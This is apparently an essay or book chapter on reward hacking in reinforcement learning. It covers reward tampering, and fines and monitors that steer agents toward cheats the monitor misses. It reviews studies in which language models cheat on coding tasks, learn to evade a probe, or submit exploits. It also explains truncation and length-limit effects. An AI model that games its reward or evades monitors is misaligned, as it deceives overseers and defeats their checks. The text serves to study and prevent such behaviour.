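Replacing ordinary rewards with approval, even without decoupling, produced most of the drop in tampering. An agent trained on approval tampered when it came across the blocks but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. The approval scores came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the true rewards, so the experiment tests protection against tampering when the supervisor is nearly ideal.

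Decoupled approval can't correct a supervisor's mistakes. If the CUDA agent asked about suppressing error messages, a supervisor who understood the command could rate it poorly without relying on the log, but one who didn't might approve it. The agent would then learn to suppress errors even without tampering with its feedback.

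## Tests and penalties that catch only some harms

A developer who knows that a reward misses some harms can add a monitor to detect them and penalize the agent for each one detected. Li and colleagues do this with a verifier that makes few mistakes. But most monitors catch some kinds of harm far more often than others, so the penalty can push the agent towards the kinds they miss.

### Expected penalties

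Suppose a behaviour earns a recorded reward of g, the monitor flags it with probability d, and each flag brings a fine of F. The behaviour's average recorded return is

g − dF.

If honest work earns c and never triggers the monitor, cheating pays less than honest work when

F > (g − c)/d.

This is the same as the earlier condition for taking the shortcut, except that the fine replaces the harm. Economists apply the same reasoning to crime. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, treats a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction as an expected punishment of $100.

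Suppose the agent now has three options. Honest work earns a reward of 0.6. An obvious cheat earns 1, and the monitor catches it 80 per cent of the time. A subtle cheat earns 0.9, and the monitor catches it 10 per cent of the time.

| Fine | Honest work | Obvious cheat | Subtle cheat | Action that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | obvious cheat |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | subtle cheat |
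| 4 | 0.6 | −2.2 | 0.5 | honest work |

A fine between about 0.14 and 3 makes the agent switch from the obvious cheat to the subtle one. The agent still cheats every time, but the share of flagged attempts falls from 80 to 10 per cent, which could be mistaken for progress. If the subtle cheat does more damage, the fine makes things worse. A fine above 3 makes honest work the best choice. If the monitor caught the subtle cheat only 1 per cent of the time, the fine would have to exceed 30, and no fine would be large enough if the monitor never caught it.

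False alarms raise the fine needed to deter cheating. If the monitor flags honest work with probability f, the fine must exceed (g − c)/(d − f). With f at 5 per cent, this threshold doubles from 3 to 6 for the subtle cheat. With f at 10 per cent, the monitor flags honest work as often as the subtle cheat, so no fine can deter that cheat. Stigler notes that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence in the same way.

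A flat penalty also gives the agent no reason to choose a smaller cheat over a larger one. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000.

### A kind of cheating the monitor never sees

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested the case where d is zero. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles set as programming tasks. Three kinds of cheating earned reward, and a monitor caught every case of one kind and none of the other two.

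Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7 per cent of attempts, including 1.6 per cent in which it cheated in an undetectable way. Training with a penalty eliminated detectable cheating, but undetectable cheating rose to about 26 per cent of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference, as the formula predicts.

The developer would see no flags and might conclude that the model was honest. Ward and colleagues simulated this by choosing among the standard methods based only on recorded reward and detected cheating. They selected a model trained with the penalty, which cheated in 28 per cent of attempts.

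GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parts of the model learn from an attempt. It freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to each layer, called "retain" and "forget". Both sets are active while the model attempts the task. Training then updates both sets unless the monitor flags the attempt, in which case it updates only the forget set, at double strength. After training, the developer removes the forget set.

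A flagged cheat still earns its full reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to a cheat that the monitor misses. In the three-option example, the fine stays at zero and the agent keeps choosing the obvious cheat. The developer then deletes most of what the agent learned from that cheat. The model also practises on separate coding problems with only the retain set active, so that it still works after the deletion.

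With both sets active, the GRAFT-trained model used the detectable cheat in up to 38 per cent of attempts. Without the forget set, it cheated in 1.6 per cent, less than before training. The share of puzzles it solved honestly rose from 60.2 to 79.2 per cent in the paper's detailed results, although the main text gives the gain as roughly 16 points. A version that updated both sets on every attempt solved about as many puzzles but still cheated in about 22 per cent of attempts, so the reduction in cheating came from the routing.

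Undetectable cheating never became common in this experiment, probably because detectable cheating already earned high reward. That can't be the whole explanation, since GRAFT also reduced undetectable cheating in some smaller environments where the model kept trying it throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget set may also absorb what the model learns from those attempts, but they call their evidence for this weak.

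They also lowered the monitor's detection rate in six small environments, to as little as 10 per cent of the cheats it could in principle recognise. GRAFT led to less cheating than penalties at every rate, but often to worse performance on the task. If the model comes to cheat on every attempt, GRAFT has no honest solutions to train it on. In one environment, the final model trained with GRAFT cheated about 60 per cent of the time when they swapped which cheats the monitor could detect.

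Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings where penalties fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. Their reinforcement learning experiments also used simple rule-based monitors, and a monitor built from a language model might behave differently.

### Monitors that get worse during training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used more realistic monitors. They trained Qwen3-4B to write code, answer medical questions and write biographies, with a loophole in the reward for each task. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a larger language model that judged the answers. They ran every experiment ten times with the training data in different orders.

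In the coding task, most runs still ended in reward hacking when either monitor imposed a penalty. Wong and colleagues compared these monitors with simulated ones, which randomly replaced some correct verdicts with wrong ones. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors give every hack the same chance of detection, so the model can't lower its expected penalty by switching from one hack to another.

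The 90 per cent monitor worked because it made hacking less rewarding on average than an honest attempt. A hack earned 3.5, but a 90 per cent chance of a penalty of 3 reduced the average to 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35 per cent of the time and averaged about 1.25 after penalties for false alarms. By the same arithmetic, hacking becomes the better choice when the monitor's accuracy falls below about 82 per cent. Random errors prevent the model from exploiting a blind spot, but the penalty can still be too small to deter hacking.

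A real monitor's detection rate can change as the model learns. In the first three coding runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent. Three other judges that were not used in training lost between 30 and 34 per cent on the same runs, so a second judge may not be an independent check. All the judges had scored about equally well before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it.

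Small or infrequent penalties didn't reduce hacking. Stronger ones suppressed it but also made the model more likely to learn to evade the probe. Under the strongest type of penalty, 40 per cent of runs broke down and produced almost no correct answers.

Making the problems easier reduced hacking even without a monitor. All ten runs hacked on the hard problems, compared with six out of ten on the easy ones. A hack still earned more reward than an honest attempt on the easy problems, so the incentive to hack remained. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent honest successes give training something other than hacks to reinforce.

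They then combined easier problems with more sensitive monitors, and either used a stronger judge or discarded the attempts that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. In the medical task, this cut hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, but the probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68 per cent of the hacks in its training data but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

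*HACKTRACE* (2026) shows the effect of the penalty's size more directly. Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 for code that passed the visible tests, minus λ times a monitor's cheating score between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, even a shortcut with the maximum cheating score receives 0.5, while an honest attempt that fails receives 0. After 120 training steps at this setting, the cheating rate was 81 per cent with the paper's own monitor and 53 per cent with one based on self-reports. With λ at 1, both rates were between 30 and 39 per cent. Later in training, still with λ at 1, the rate fell to 0.0 per cent with the paper's monitor but was 50.9 per cent with the self-report monitor.

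With a weak monitor based on word frequencies, cheating returned to 46 per cent of the attempts that passed, even under a large penalty (λ = 10). The paper's own monitor, which had not influenced that run, flagged 96 per cent of those cheats. A held-out monitor can therefore stay accurate, but developers can't assume that it will, because the held-out judges in the coding task did not.

### Random audits

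Checking attempts at random is another way to remove a blind spot. If auditors examine a random quarter of all attempts and always recognise cheating, both cheats in the three-option example have a detection rate of 25 per cent. A fine above 1.6 then makes honest work the best choice. With the original monitor, the fine had to be above 3, even though the monitor caught 80 per cent of the obvious cheats.

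Moya and colleagues showed that one can't tell from a training record alone which accepted answers are wrong. They also tested a correction based on audits. They trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a checker that looked at only part of each answer. After ordinary training, 99.4 per cent of the model's answers passed the checker, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2 per cent, and auditing all of them raised it only slightly further, to 97.2 per cent.

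The correction lowers the probability of wrong answers that auditors have found, but removes any part of that change that would affect how often answers pass. Passing answers are either correct or wrong, so if the pass rate stays the same and wrong passing answers become rarer, correct ones must become more common by the same amount.

Moya and colleagues prove that this works if the audits cover every wrong answer the model might give, the checker never rejects a correct one, and the correction outweighs the reward. The experiment with a quarter of the answers doesn't meet the coverage condition. It probably succeeded because the wrong answers were similar, so learning to avoid some taught the model to avoid the rest. Rare and unusual harms would be harder to correct this way.

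### Visible and held-out tests

Software tests also catch only some faults. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and run them as often as they liked. Held-out tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

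Among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between visible and held-out test pass rates was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, but length explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

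Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Nearly all the models passed almost every visible test, so the difference between strong and weak models appeared only in the held-out results. A developer who switched to a cheaper model might see the same visible score and get a much worse program.

Deliberate exploits were rare. In a typical failure, a database program handled each type of query separately but couldn't combine them, so it passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones. A gap between visible and held-out scores may reflect a lack of ability as well as a poor incentive. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding visible tests that combined features. The gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agent was able to combine features but hadn't been getting the feedback it needed to do so. On a compiler task, however,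 the gap grew by 25 points.

Choosing among attempts by visible score can have the same effect as training on it. In one run on the compiler task, the agent first wrote a program that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out tests. The search procedure later replaced it with one that passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and 0 per cent of the held-out tests.

### Attempts that earned nothing

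Stronger checks can stop agents from getting reward through exploits. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 combinations of coding agent and model on 20 tasks that would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. They had another agent search each task for loopholes beforehand, restricted what the agents could access during the runs, and combined several kinds of test at the end.

The agents took at least one step towards an exploit in 13.8 per cent of the 1,300 runs, and in 10.2 per cent they submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checks. None of these 132 submissions earned any reward. GPT-5.5 submitted such attempts in 26.0 per cent of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 per cent.

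These rates are lower bounds because Desai and colleagues could count only exploits that left a trace in the logs or set off an alarm. Other exploits could have earned reward unnoticed. Even for the kinds of exploit they could recognise, 132 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 2 per cent. That rate would matter little in a single evaluation, but a training run with millions of attempts could produce successes and reinforce them.

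### Testing whether the missing signal is the cause

SpecBench and SWE-Marathon measure how models behave after training. They can't show which rewards caused that behavior, because the models also differ in size, data and much else. To show that the missing signal is the cause, researchers would need to train the same model with and without that signal.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of study. The task was to find a general rule for why some trains went east and others west. A weak checker tested only whether an answer gave the right direction for the trains in the question. A stricter one also renamed the trains, which doesn't affect a general rule but exposes an answer tied to particular trains.

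Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, sometimes gave answers that passed only the weak check, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. That comparison leaves other explanations open, so Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model identically, except that one learned from the weak checker and the other from the strict one. The gap between the two checkers' scores opened midway through training and kept growing for the copy trained with the weak checker, but stayed near zero for the other.

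A missing signal doesn't always have such a large effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short programming tasks. Training used either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and ran each version five times. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but models trained with them did only 0.20 points worse on held-out tasks than models trained with the larger set. Zhang could rule out a loss of more than about 0.75 points.

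Nearly half of the falsely accepted programs contained real errors, so the leak was not just an artefact of the larger test set. But their share of the rewarded programs stayed at about 15 per cent throughout training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. On the task with the largest persistent leak, the model wrote 55 programs with confirmed errors, all different. The main runs lasted 400 steps, and Zhang found no growth in false passes when training continued to 800. A larger model, or one trained for much longer, might still learn to exploit the leak.

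## Episodes cut off by a time limit

Even a perfect monitor can't detect harm that happens after the episode ends. Most training episodes have a time limit, which is 1,000 steps in common simulations of walking robots. Frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience, but the learning algorithm needs a value for the rewards that would have followed the limit, and a common programming mistake sets that value to zero.

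### The update at the end of an episode

Many algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the return from each state s onwards. When an action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards a target. If the episode has terminated, nothing more can follow, so the target is

y = r.

In every other case, including truncation, the target is

y = r + γV(s′).

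Using V(s′) in place of rewards not yet seen is called *bootstrapping*.

The designer has to decide whether the end of a task counts as termination or truncation. *Gymnasium* gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the agent can finish at a speed that would make it crash just afterwards. The agent should drive more slowly and safely if the line only truncates the episode, because it should act as if the race continued. The designer faces a similar decision when a language model's response reaches a length limit.

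An algorithm that uses y = r at a time limit sets all later harm to zero. Suppose a state gives a reward of −1 at every step for ever. With γ = 0.99, its true value is −100. If one in ten recorded steps from this state is the last of its episode, and the algorithm treats those steps as terminations, its estimate settles where

V = −1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × V,

which gives about −9.2. More than 90 per cent of the harm has disappeared, although the learner recorded every penalty before each cut-off.

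When the missing rewards are positive, the same mistake makes the agent too cautious. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes training in which an expert can end the episode by stopping the agent. When the algorithm treated stops as terminations, the agent learned to avoid them above all else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even without an explicit penalty, because a stop removed all later reward. Treating stops as truncations avoided the problem. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) reports a similar bias in evaluating policies for robots that handle objects, where counting a timed-out attempt as one that would never succeed undervalues the policy.

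Harm can continue after the event that ends an episode. *ReBound* (2026), which trains driving agents, points out that if a learner treats a collision as a termination, it estimates only the return up to the first collision. Any later harm from the crash goes uncounted unless the designer accounts for it in the reward for the crash itself.

### The Last Moment problem

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect of a time limit with two states, A and B. In A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. The agent can't leave B, where every step has a reward of −1. The episode stops after a fixed number of steps.

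An agent that knows how much time is left stays in A until the last step and then jumps, for a return of 1. This is the best policy if the task really ends there. Over an unlimited future with γ = 0.99, the same jump is worth

1 − (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 1 − 99 = −98.

Staying is worth 0 in both cases. If the task continues after the cut-off, jumping is reward hacking, because it raises the recorded return by 1 but lowers the true return by 98.

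An agent that can't observe the time does better here. If episodes last three or more steps and rewards aren't discounted, its best policy is never to jump, because a jump at an unknown time is likely to be followed by several penalties.

The clock matters in the same way in the original shortcut example, where a shortcut's harm of 2 has a probability of 0.05 of appearing at each step. An agent that knows how many steps remain takes the shortcut only in the last five steps of each episode. These five shortcuts raise its recorded return by about 1.05 and lower its true return by 8. Extending the episode from 100 steps to 1,000 makes them a smaller share of the agent's actions but doesn't reduce their number per episode.

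An agent that can't observe the current time step has to judge the shortcut by its average result over the whole episode. If it learns from complete recorded returns, it always takes the shortcut in episodes of up to ten steps and never takes it in longer ones.

Hiding the clock is a poor general remedy, though, because some tasks have a deadline. In another problem from Pardo and colleagues, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars has to reach an exit before time runs out. Waiting has a 50 per cent chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance, but also a 10 per cent chance of a collision that ends the episode. When the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better. With two steps left, it is better to wait first and overtake only if the car hasn't moved, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for overtaking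 at once. An agent without a clock can't follow that plan. Agents may also be able to infer the time from other observations, such as distance travelled.

Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend giving the agent the remaining time when the limit is part of the task, which they call *time-awareness*. They tested it with PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, and it improved performance and stability on many of them. One task was Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With episodes of 300 steps, the time-aware agent hopped efficiently and then threw itself forward just before the limit, which they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

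### Partial-episode bootstrapping

For tasks that continue beyond the limit, Pardo and colleagues propose *partial-episode bootstrapping*. The episode still stops at the limit, but the algorithm adds the discounted value of the last state, as it would after any other step. This way, the time limit restarts the simulation without changing the agent's objective.

In the Last Moment problem, this gives the right answer once the agent has spent a little time in the trap. Suppose V(B) starts at 0 and each update replaces the old estimate. The first recorded step that starts in B lowers V(B) to −1, and the second lowers it to −1.99. A jump on the last step then appears to be worth 1 − 0.99 × 1.99 = −0.97, so the agent prefers to stay. With more such steps, V(B) approaches −100 and the value of the jump approaches −98. Two-step episodes in which the agent jumps immediately provide all the necessary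 data.

With this method, a Hopper agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Hopper falls easily, and falling terminates the episode, so the training data contained many examples of what follows a bad landing. When agents were trained on 50-step episodes and tested on 1,000-step ones, the method also did far better than ordinary PPO at pushing a cube to a series of targets.

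In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found similar improvements with a different algorithm, TD3. The gains were largest for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, which reached the time limit more often.

The correction takes one line of code, but programmers often left it out. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned the same "done" signal whether an episode terminated or was cut off by a time limit, and put the reason in a separate field that many users overlooked. DQN is a well-known algorithm that uses bootstrapping, but only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" handled the difference correctly in July 2022, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*.

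Gym 0.26 and all versions of Gymnasium return separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals. The developers considered a special "done" value that would also indicate why the episode ended, but rejected it because old programs would have kept running without distinguishing the two cases. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* shows the incorrect and correct updates side by side. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction the "most consequential implementation detail" in reinforcement learning.

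Even with separate signals, a program can bootstrap from the wrong state. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), which describes a library for computing returns on graphics processors, points out that the next state in memory after a truncation usually belongs to a new episode, so the program has to store the value of the cut-off state separately. The paper also notes that another library, PufferLib 3.0, still uses a single signal.

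### States that no recorded step leaves

Partial-episode bootstrapping depends on the accuracy of V(s′). Suppose every episode in the Last Moment problem starts in A and lasts one step. The agent can jump into B, but no recorded step ever starts there, so V(B) keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, the jump still looks worth 1 after a million episodes, just as it would if the algorithm had treated the cut-off as a termination. The agent chooses correctly if V(B) happens to start at −100.

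Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions and suggest varying the states in which episodes start. Starting some episodes in B would solve this problem. Varied starts can also let the learner combine what it learns from separate short episodes. If a harm always appears 20 steps after an action, 10-step episodes that start with the action never reach it. Adding episodes that start 10 steps after the action would let the learner see the harm and pass its value back to the earlier steps. Choosing where episodes start is easy in a simulator but often impossible when the harm happens to real people years later.

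The state also has to show that a harm is on its way. In the shortcut example, suppose the agent can see when a harm is pending. Without discounting, the value U of a pending harm satisfies

U = 0.05 × (−2) + 0.95 × U,

so U = −2, and short episodes are enough to learn it. But if the state looks the same after a shortcut as after a careful action, V(s′) is also the same. Bootstrapping then adds the same amount to both actions, and the shortcut stays ahead by 0.4, as it did when the learner charged each harm to whatever action the agent was taking at the time.

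Sims, Lu and colleagues found that unvisited states can do much more damage than a wrong value for a single action (*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset by practising in a simulator built from it. Developers limit each practice run to a few steps from a state in the dataset so that the simulator's errors don't accumulate. Some states can then be reached only on the last step of a run. The algorithm uses the values of these *edge-of-reach* states in its targets but never updates those values with data.

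Some of those values will be too high by chance. The agent prefers actions with high estimates, so it moves towards the overestimated states, and bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. In a simple test with runs of 10 steps instead of 30, the estimates grew without limit and the agent ended up ignoring the reward. Supplying the correct values for edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training, solved the problem completely.

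Making the simulator more accurate can make this failure worse. Existing methods penalised states where the simulator was uncertain, which were often edge-of-reach states. With an exact simulator, the penalty was zero. The table gives normalised scores for three simulated robots, using datasets that combine medium-quality and expert behaviour. MOBILE was the best earlier method, and Sims and colleagues propose RAVL.

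| Robot | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, exact simulator | RAVL, exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

RAVL relies on disagreement between networks, as the cautious plant-watering robot does. It trains several value networks and uses their lowest estimate in each target, which tends to give low values to states that have never been updated.

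Bootstrapping can't help if the learner uses only the rewards in a fixed window. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct a task in which a greedy action earns 1 at each step, but taking it even once leads to a penalty of M after the window has closed. With ten steps and M = 1,000, always taking the greedy action gives a recorded return of 10 but a true return of −990, while never taking it gives 0. The loss grows with M, which can be any size.

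In another example from Nidadala and Guthi, the first action decides the final outcome, but the learner sees only segments that start after that action and stop before the outcome. Good and bad choices then produce identical data. They conclude that short segments are safe only if policies with different true returns also produce different segments. That condition isn't sufficient. In the task with greedy actions, the policies do produce different segments, but a learner that maximises the reward in each segment still chooses the wrong policy.

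### Discounting as a gradual cut-off

A discount factor also limits how far ahead an agent looks, but gradually. With γ = 0.99, a harm 460 steps away counts for about 1 per cent of its size. If the shortcut's harm of 2 always came after a fixed delay, the agent would take the shortcut whenever that delay was over 160 steps. With γ = 0.999, the threshold would be 1,608 steps.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that discounting is equivalent to a random time limit. Discounting rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step gives the same expected return as leaving them undiscounted in an episode that has a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each step. Such an episode lasts 100 steps on average.

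They use this to discourage violations of safety limits, such as excessive force on a simulated joint. Each violation reduces the current reward and lowers the discount factor for everything after it, as if the episode had become more likely to stop. This works as a penalty because their rewards are never negative. In the Last Moment problem, a shorter future would reduce the loss from the trap, so the same method would encourage the agent to jump.

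If the designer also discounts future harm at 0.99 per step, it is correct for the agent to ignore most of a harm 460 steps away. But developers often choose γ to make training stable, and the designer may care about later harm as much as earlier harm. Some safety proposals shorten the horizon on purpose, so they need another way to account for what happens later.

Discounting does make it possible to calculate how long an episode has to be. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, run some episodes past their normal limit when they first train the value estimate. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, the error from stopping is at most τ after

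ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ

extra steps. For γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and τ = 1, this is 459 steps. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) uses a closely related formula that gives 461. If a single harm could be as large as 1,000, the number of extra steps rises only to 1,146.

The formula guarantees accuracy only for the discounted return. A harm of 1,000 that happens 2,000 steps later changes that return by about two millionths, so the agent would ignore it even if every episode were long enough to include it.

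Raising the discount factor γ gives late harms more weight but makes learning harder. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) compared values of 0.99 and 0.999 on 15 simulated robot tasks with four common algorithms. The higher value usually led to worse policies. On one task with a humanoid robot, it reduced the algorithms' advantage over random behaviour by 42 to 75 per cent.

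One reason is that the value estimates become very large. If an agent receives a reward of about 5 per step, every state is worth roughly 500 at γ = 0.99 and 5,000 at γ = 0.999. The differences between actions are small by comparison, and errors in the estimates can hide them. *Reward centring* reduces this problem by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. It improved results on many of the tasks, but a high discount factor still made them somewhat worse.

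### Training without a time limit

Another option is to remove the time limit and train on a *continuing task*, in which the agent keeps acting and every reward counts. Wan and colleagues found that this is difficult if the environment never resets. On three of five such tasks, none of the four algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs. Adding random resets, with at most a 1 per cent chance at each step, often helped a great deal. The resets freed agents stuck in poor positions and kept them from drifting into increasingly unusual ones.

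Without resets, some mistakes are also permanent. The standard Hopper can't stand up after a fall, so Wan and colleagues left it out of these tests. If an agent can get permanently stuck in a bad state, no algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent may have to take the action that leads there to learn that it is a mistake.

Wan and colleagues also tested tasks in which the simulator resets a robot that is about to fall, with a penalty of 10. One version of training counted rewards only up to the reset, and the other also counted the rewards after it. The results for the humanoid robot with SAC, one of the four algorithms, were:

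| Rewards counted in training | Average reward per step | Resets in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the reset | 6.16 | 1.4 |
| Before and after the reset | 8.01 | 163.5 |

If training counts rewards only up to the reset, an agent that falls loses all its future reward, so it learns to move carefully. If training also counts rewards after the reset, the agent loses only the penalty of 10, and it earns more reward by moving fast and falling often. That policy is right if the penalty matches the actual harm of a fall. On a real robot that breaks when it falls, the same policy would be reward hacking, even though training had no time limit and recorded every reward.

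The designer can correct this by setting a more realistic penalty. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced the robot's resets from 215 to about two in 10,000 steps, and barely changed its average reward before penalties, which went from 7.64 to 7.61.

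## Responses cut off at a length limit in language-model training

Language models also train under a length limit, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its final answer, and the developer cuts the response off at a fixed length to save computing time. If the model hasn't answered by then, the checker has no final answer to grade.

In the usual setup, the model makes 8 or 16 attempts at the same problem. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. GRPO scores each attempt by its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, usually divided by the standard deviation.

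Suppose two of four attempts are correct, one is wrong and one hits the length limit. If correct attempts score 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.5. The unfinished attempt is then 0.5 below average, the same as the wrong one, even if it was one line away from the right answer. In control tasks, bootstrapping estimates the reward that would have followed a time limit, but GRPO has no value estimate to bootstrap from.

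*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) proposes sampling continuations instead. In tests with two 30-billion-parameter models, a substantial share of the attempts marked incorrect contained reasoning that was on the way to a correct solution. Some short attempts were marked correct even though the model had guessed from inconclusive reasoning. Both are ordinary errors in the reward, and sampling continuations reduces them but requires more computing.

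If every attempt hits the limit, all the rewards are 0, so the advantages are also 0 and the model learns nothing about correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on an arithmetic puzzle where a limit of 256 tokens cut off every response. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3 per cent of responses hit it, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3.

### Finishing and being right

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, split the expected reward on a problem into two factors:

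expected reward = p × a,

where p is the chance that the model finishes within the limit and a is its accuracy when it does. Training can raise either one.

The table gives an invented example. It assumes that half of the unfinished attempts would have been correct with more room.

| Model | Finishes (p) | Accuracy when finished (a) | Reward (p × a) | Accuracy with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
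| Original | 60% | 70% | 42% | 62% |
| Shorter answers, same ability | 90% | 63% | 57% | 62% |
| Shorter answers, hastier reasoning | 90% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Answers only when confident | 30% | 90% | 27% | 62% |

The second model earns 15 points more than the original but is no better at the task. The third earns 12 points more than the original and is worse at the task. Moving from the original to the third is reward hacking if the designer wants accuracy and set the limit only to save compute, but it is a real improvement if users will face the same limit.

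He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,000 tokens (8K), which it hit in about 40 per cent of its first responses. Over the next 100 steps, the reward rose mainly because more responses finished. Accuracy among finished responses fell sharply, which may be partly because more of them were answers to harder problems. When tested with a 32K limit after this stage, the model was about as accurate as before on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, although its average response had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Later stages with higher limits raised both length and accuracy.

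Test scores can also rise when the reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers only for correct formatting and moderate length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8 per cent on three mathematics tests with this reward, compared with 53.0 per cent when it was rewarded for correct answers. They conclude that training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. A Llama model did worse with the format and length reward, scoring 35.7 per cent compared with 38.7 per cent when it was rewarded for correct answers.

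Some developers penalize unfinished responses more heavily than wrong ones. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a reward of −1 for going over the limit. This strengthens the incentive to finish, but also the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer scores 0, a model close to the limit gains about 1 point by guessing, even if the guess is very unlikely to be right.

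### Masking unfinished responses

Masking, also called overlong filtering, leaves unfinished responses out of the update, so the model is neither rewarded nor punished for them. This avoids penalizing sound reasoning that runs past the limit, but it also censors feedback, because whether a response gets a reward now depends on whether the model ends it before the limit. Leaving out responses is safe only if the omissions are unrelated to the outcome, but long responses tend to come from hard problems.

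Suppose 70 per cent of finished attempts at a problem are right, and the model is partway through an attempt that has a 20 per cent chance of success. If it answers, its reward will be on average 0.5 lower than that of the other finished attempts, whereas it receives no penalty if it keeps writing until it hits the limit. Training can therefore favour running to the limit when an attempt is going badly.

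The product rule gives the general result. Write ∇ for the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, training with a reward of zero for unfinished responses follows

∇(pa) = p∇a + a∇p.

The term a∇p is the pressure to finish. Under masking, the learner compares finished attempts only with one another, which subtracts a from each of their rewards. The average update becomes

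∇(pa) − a∇p = p∇a.

Masking removes the incentive to finish within the limit. It ranks the models in the table above by the accuracy column, so the model that answers only when confident ranks first, even though it gives the fewest correct answers within the limit.

He et al. observed this when training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with an 8K-token limit. With masking, accuracy among finished responses rose, but a larger share of responses went unfinished and overall accuracy fell. They call this "a form of reward hacking", and it is one if the designer wants answers within 8K tokens. With 32K tokens, models trained with and without masking were equally accurate, so masking would neither help nor hurt a designer who cares only about that setting.

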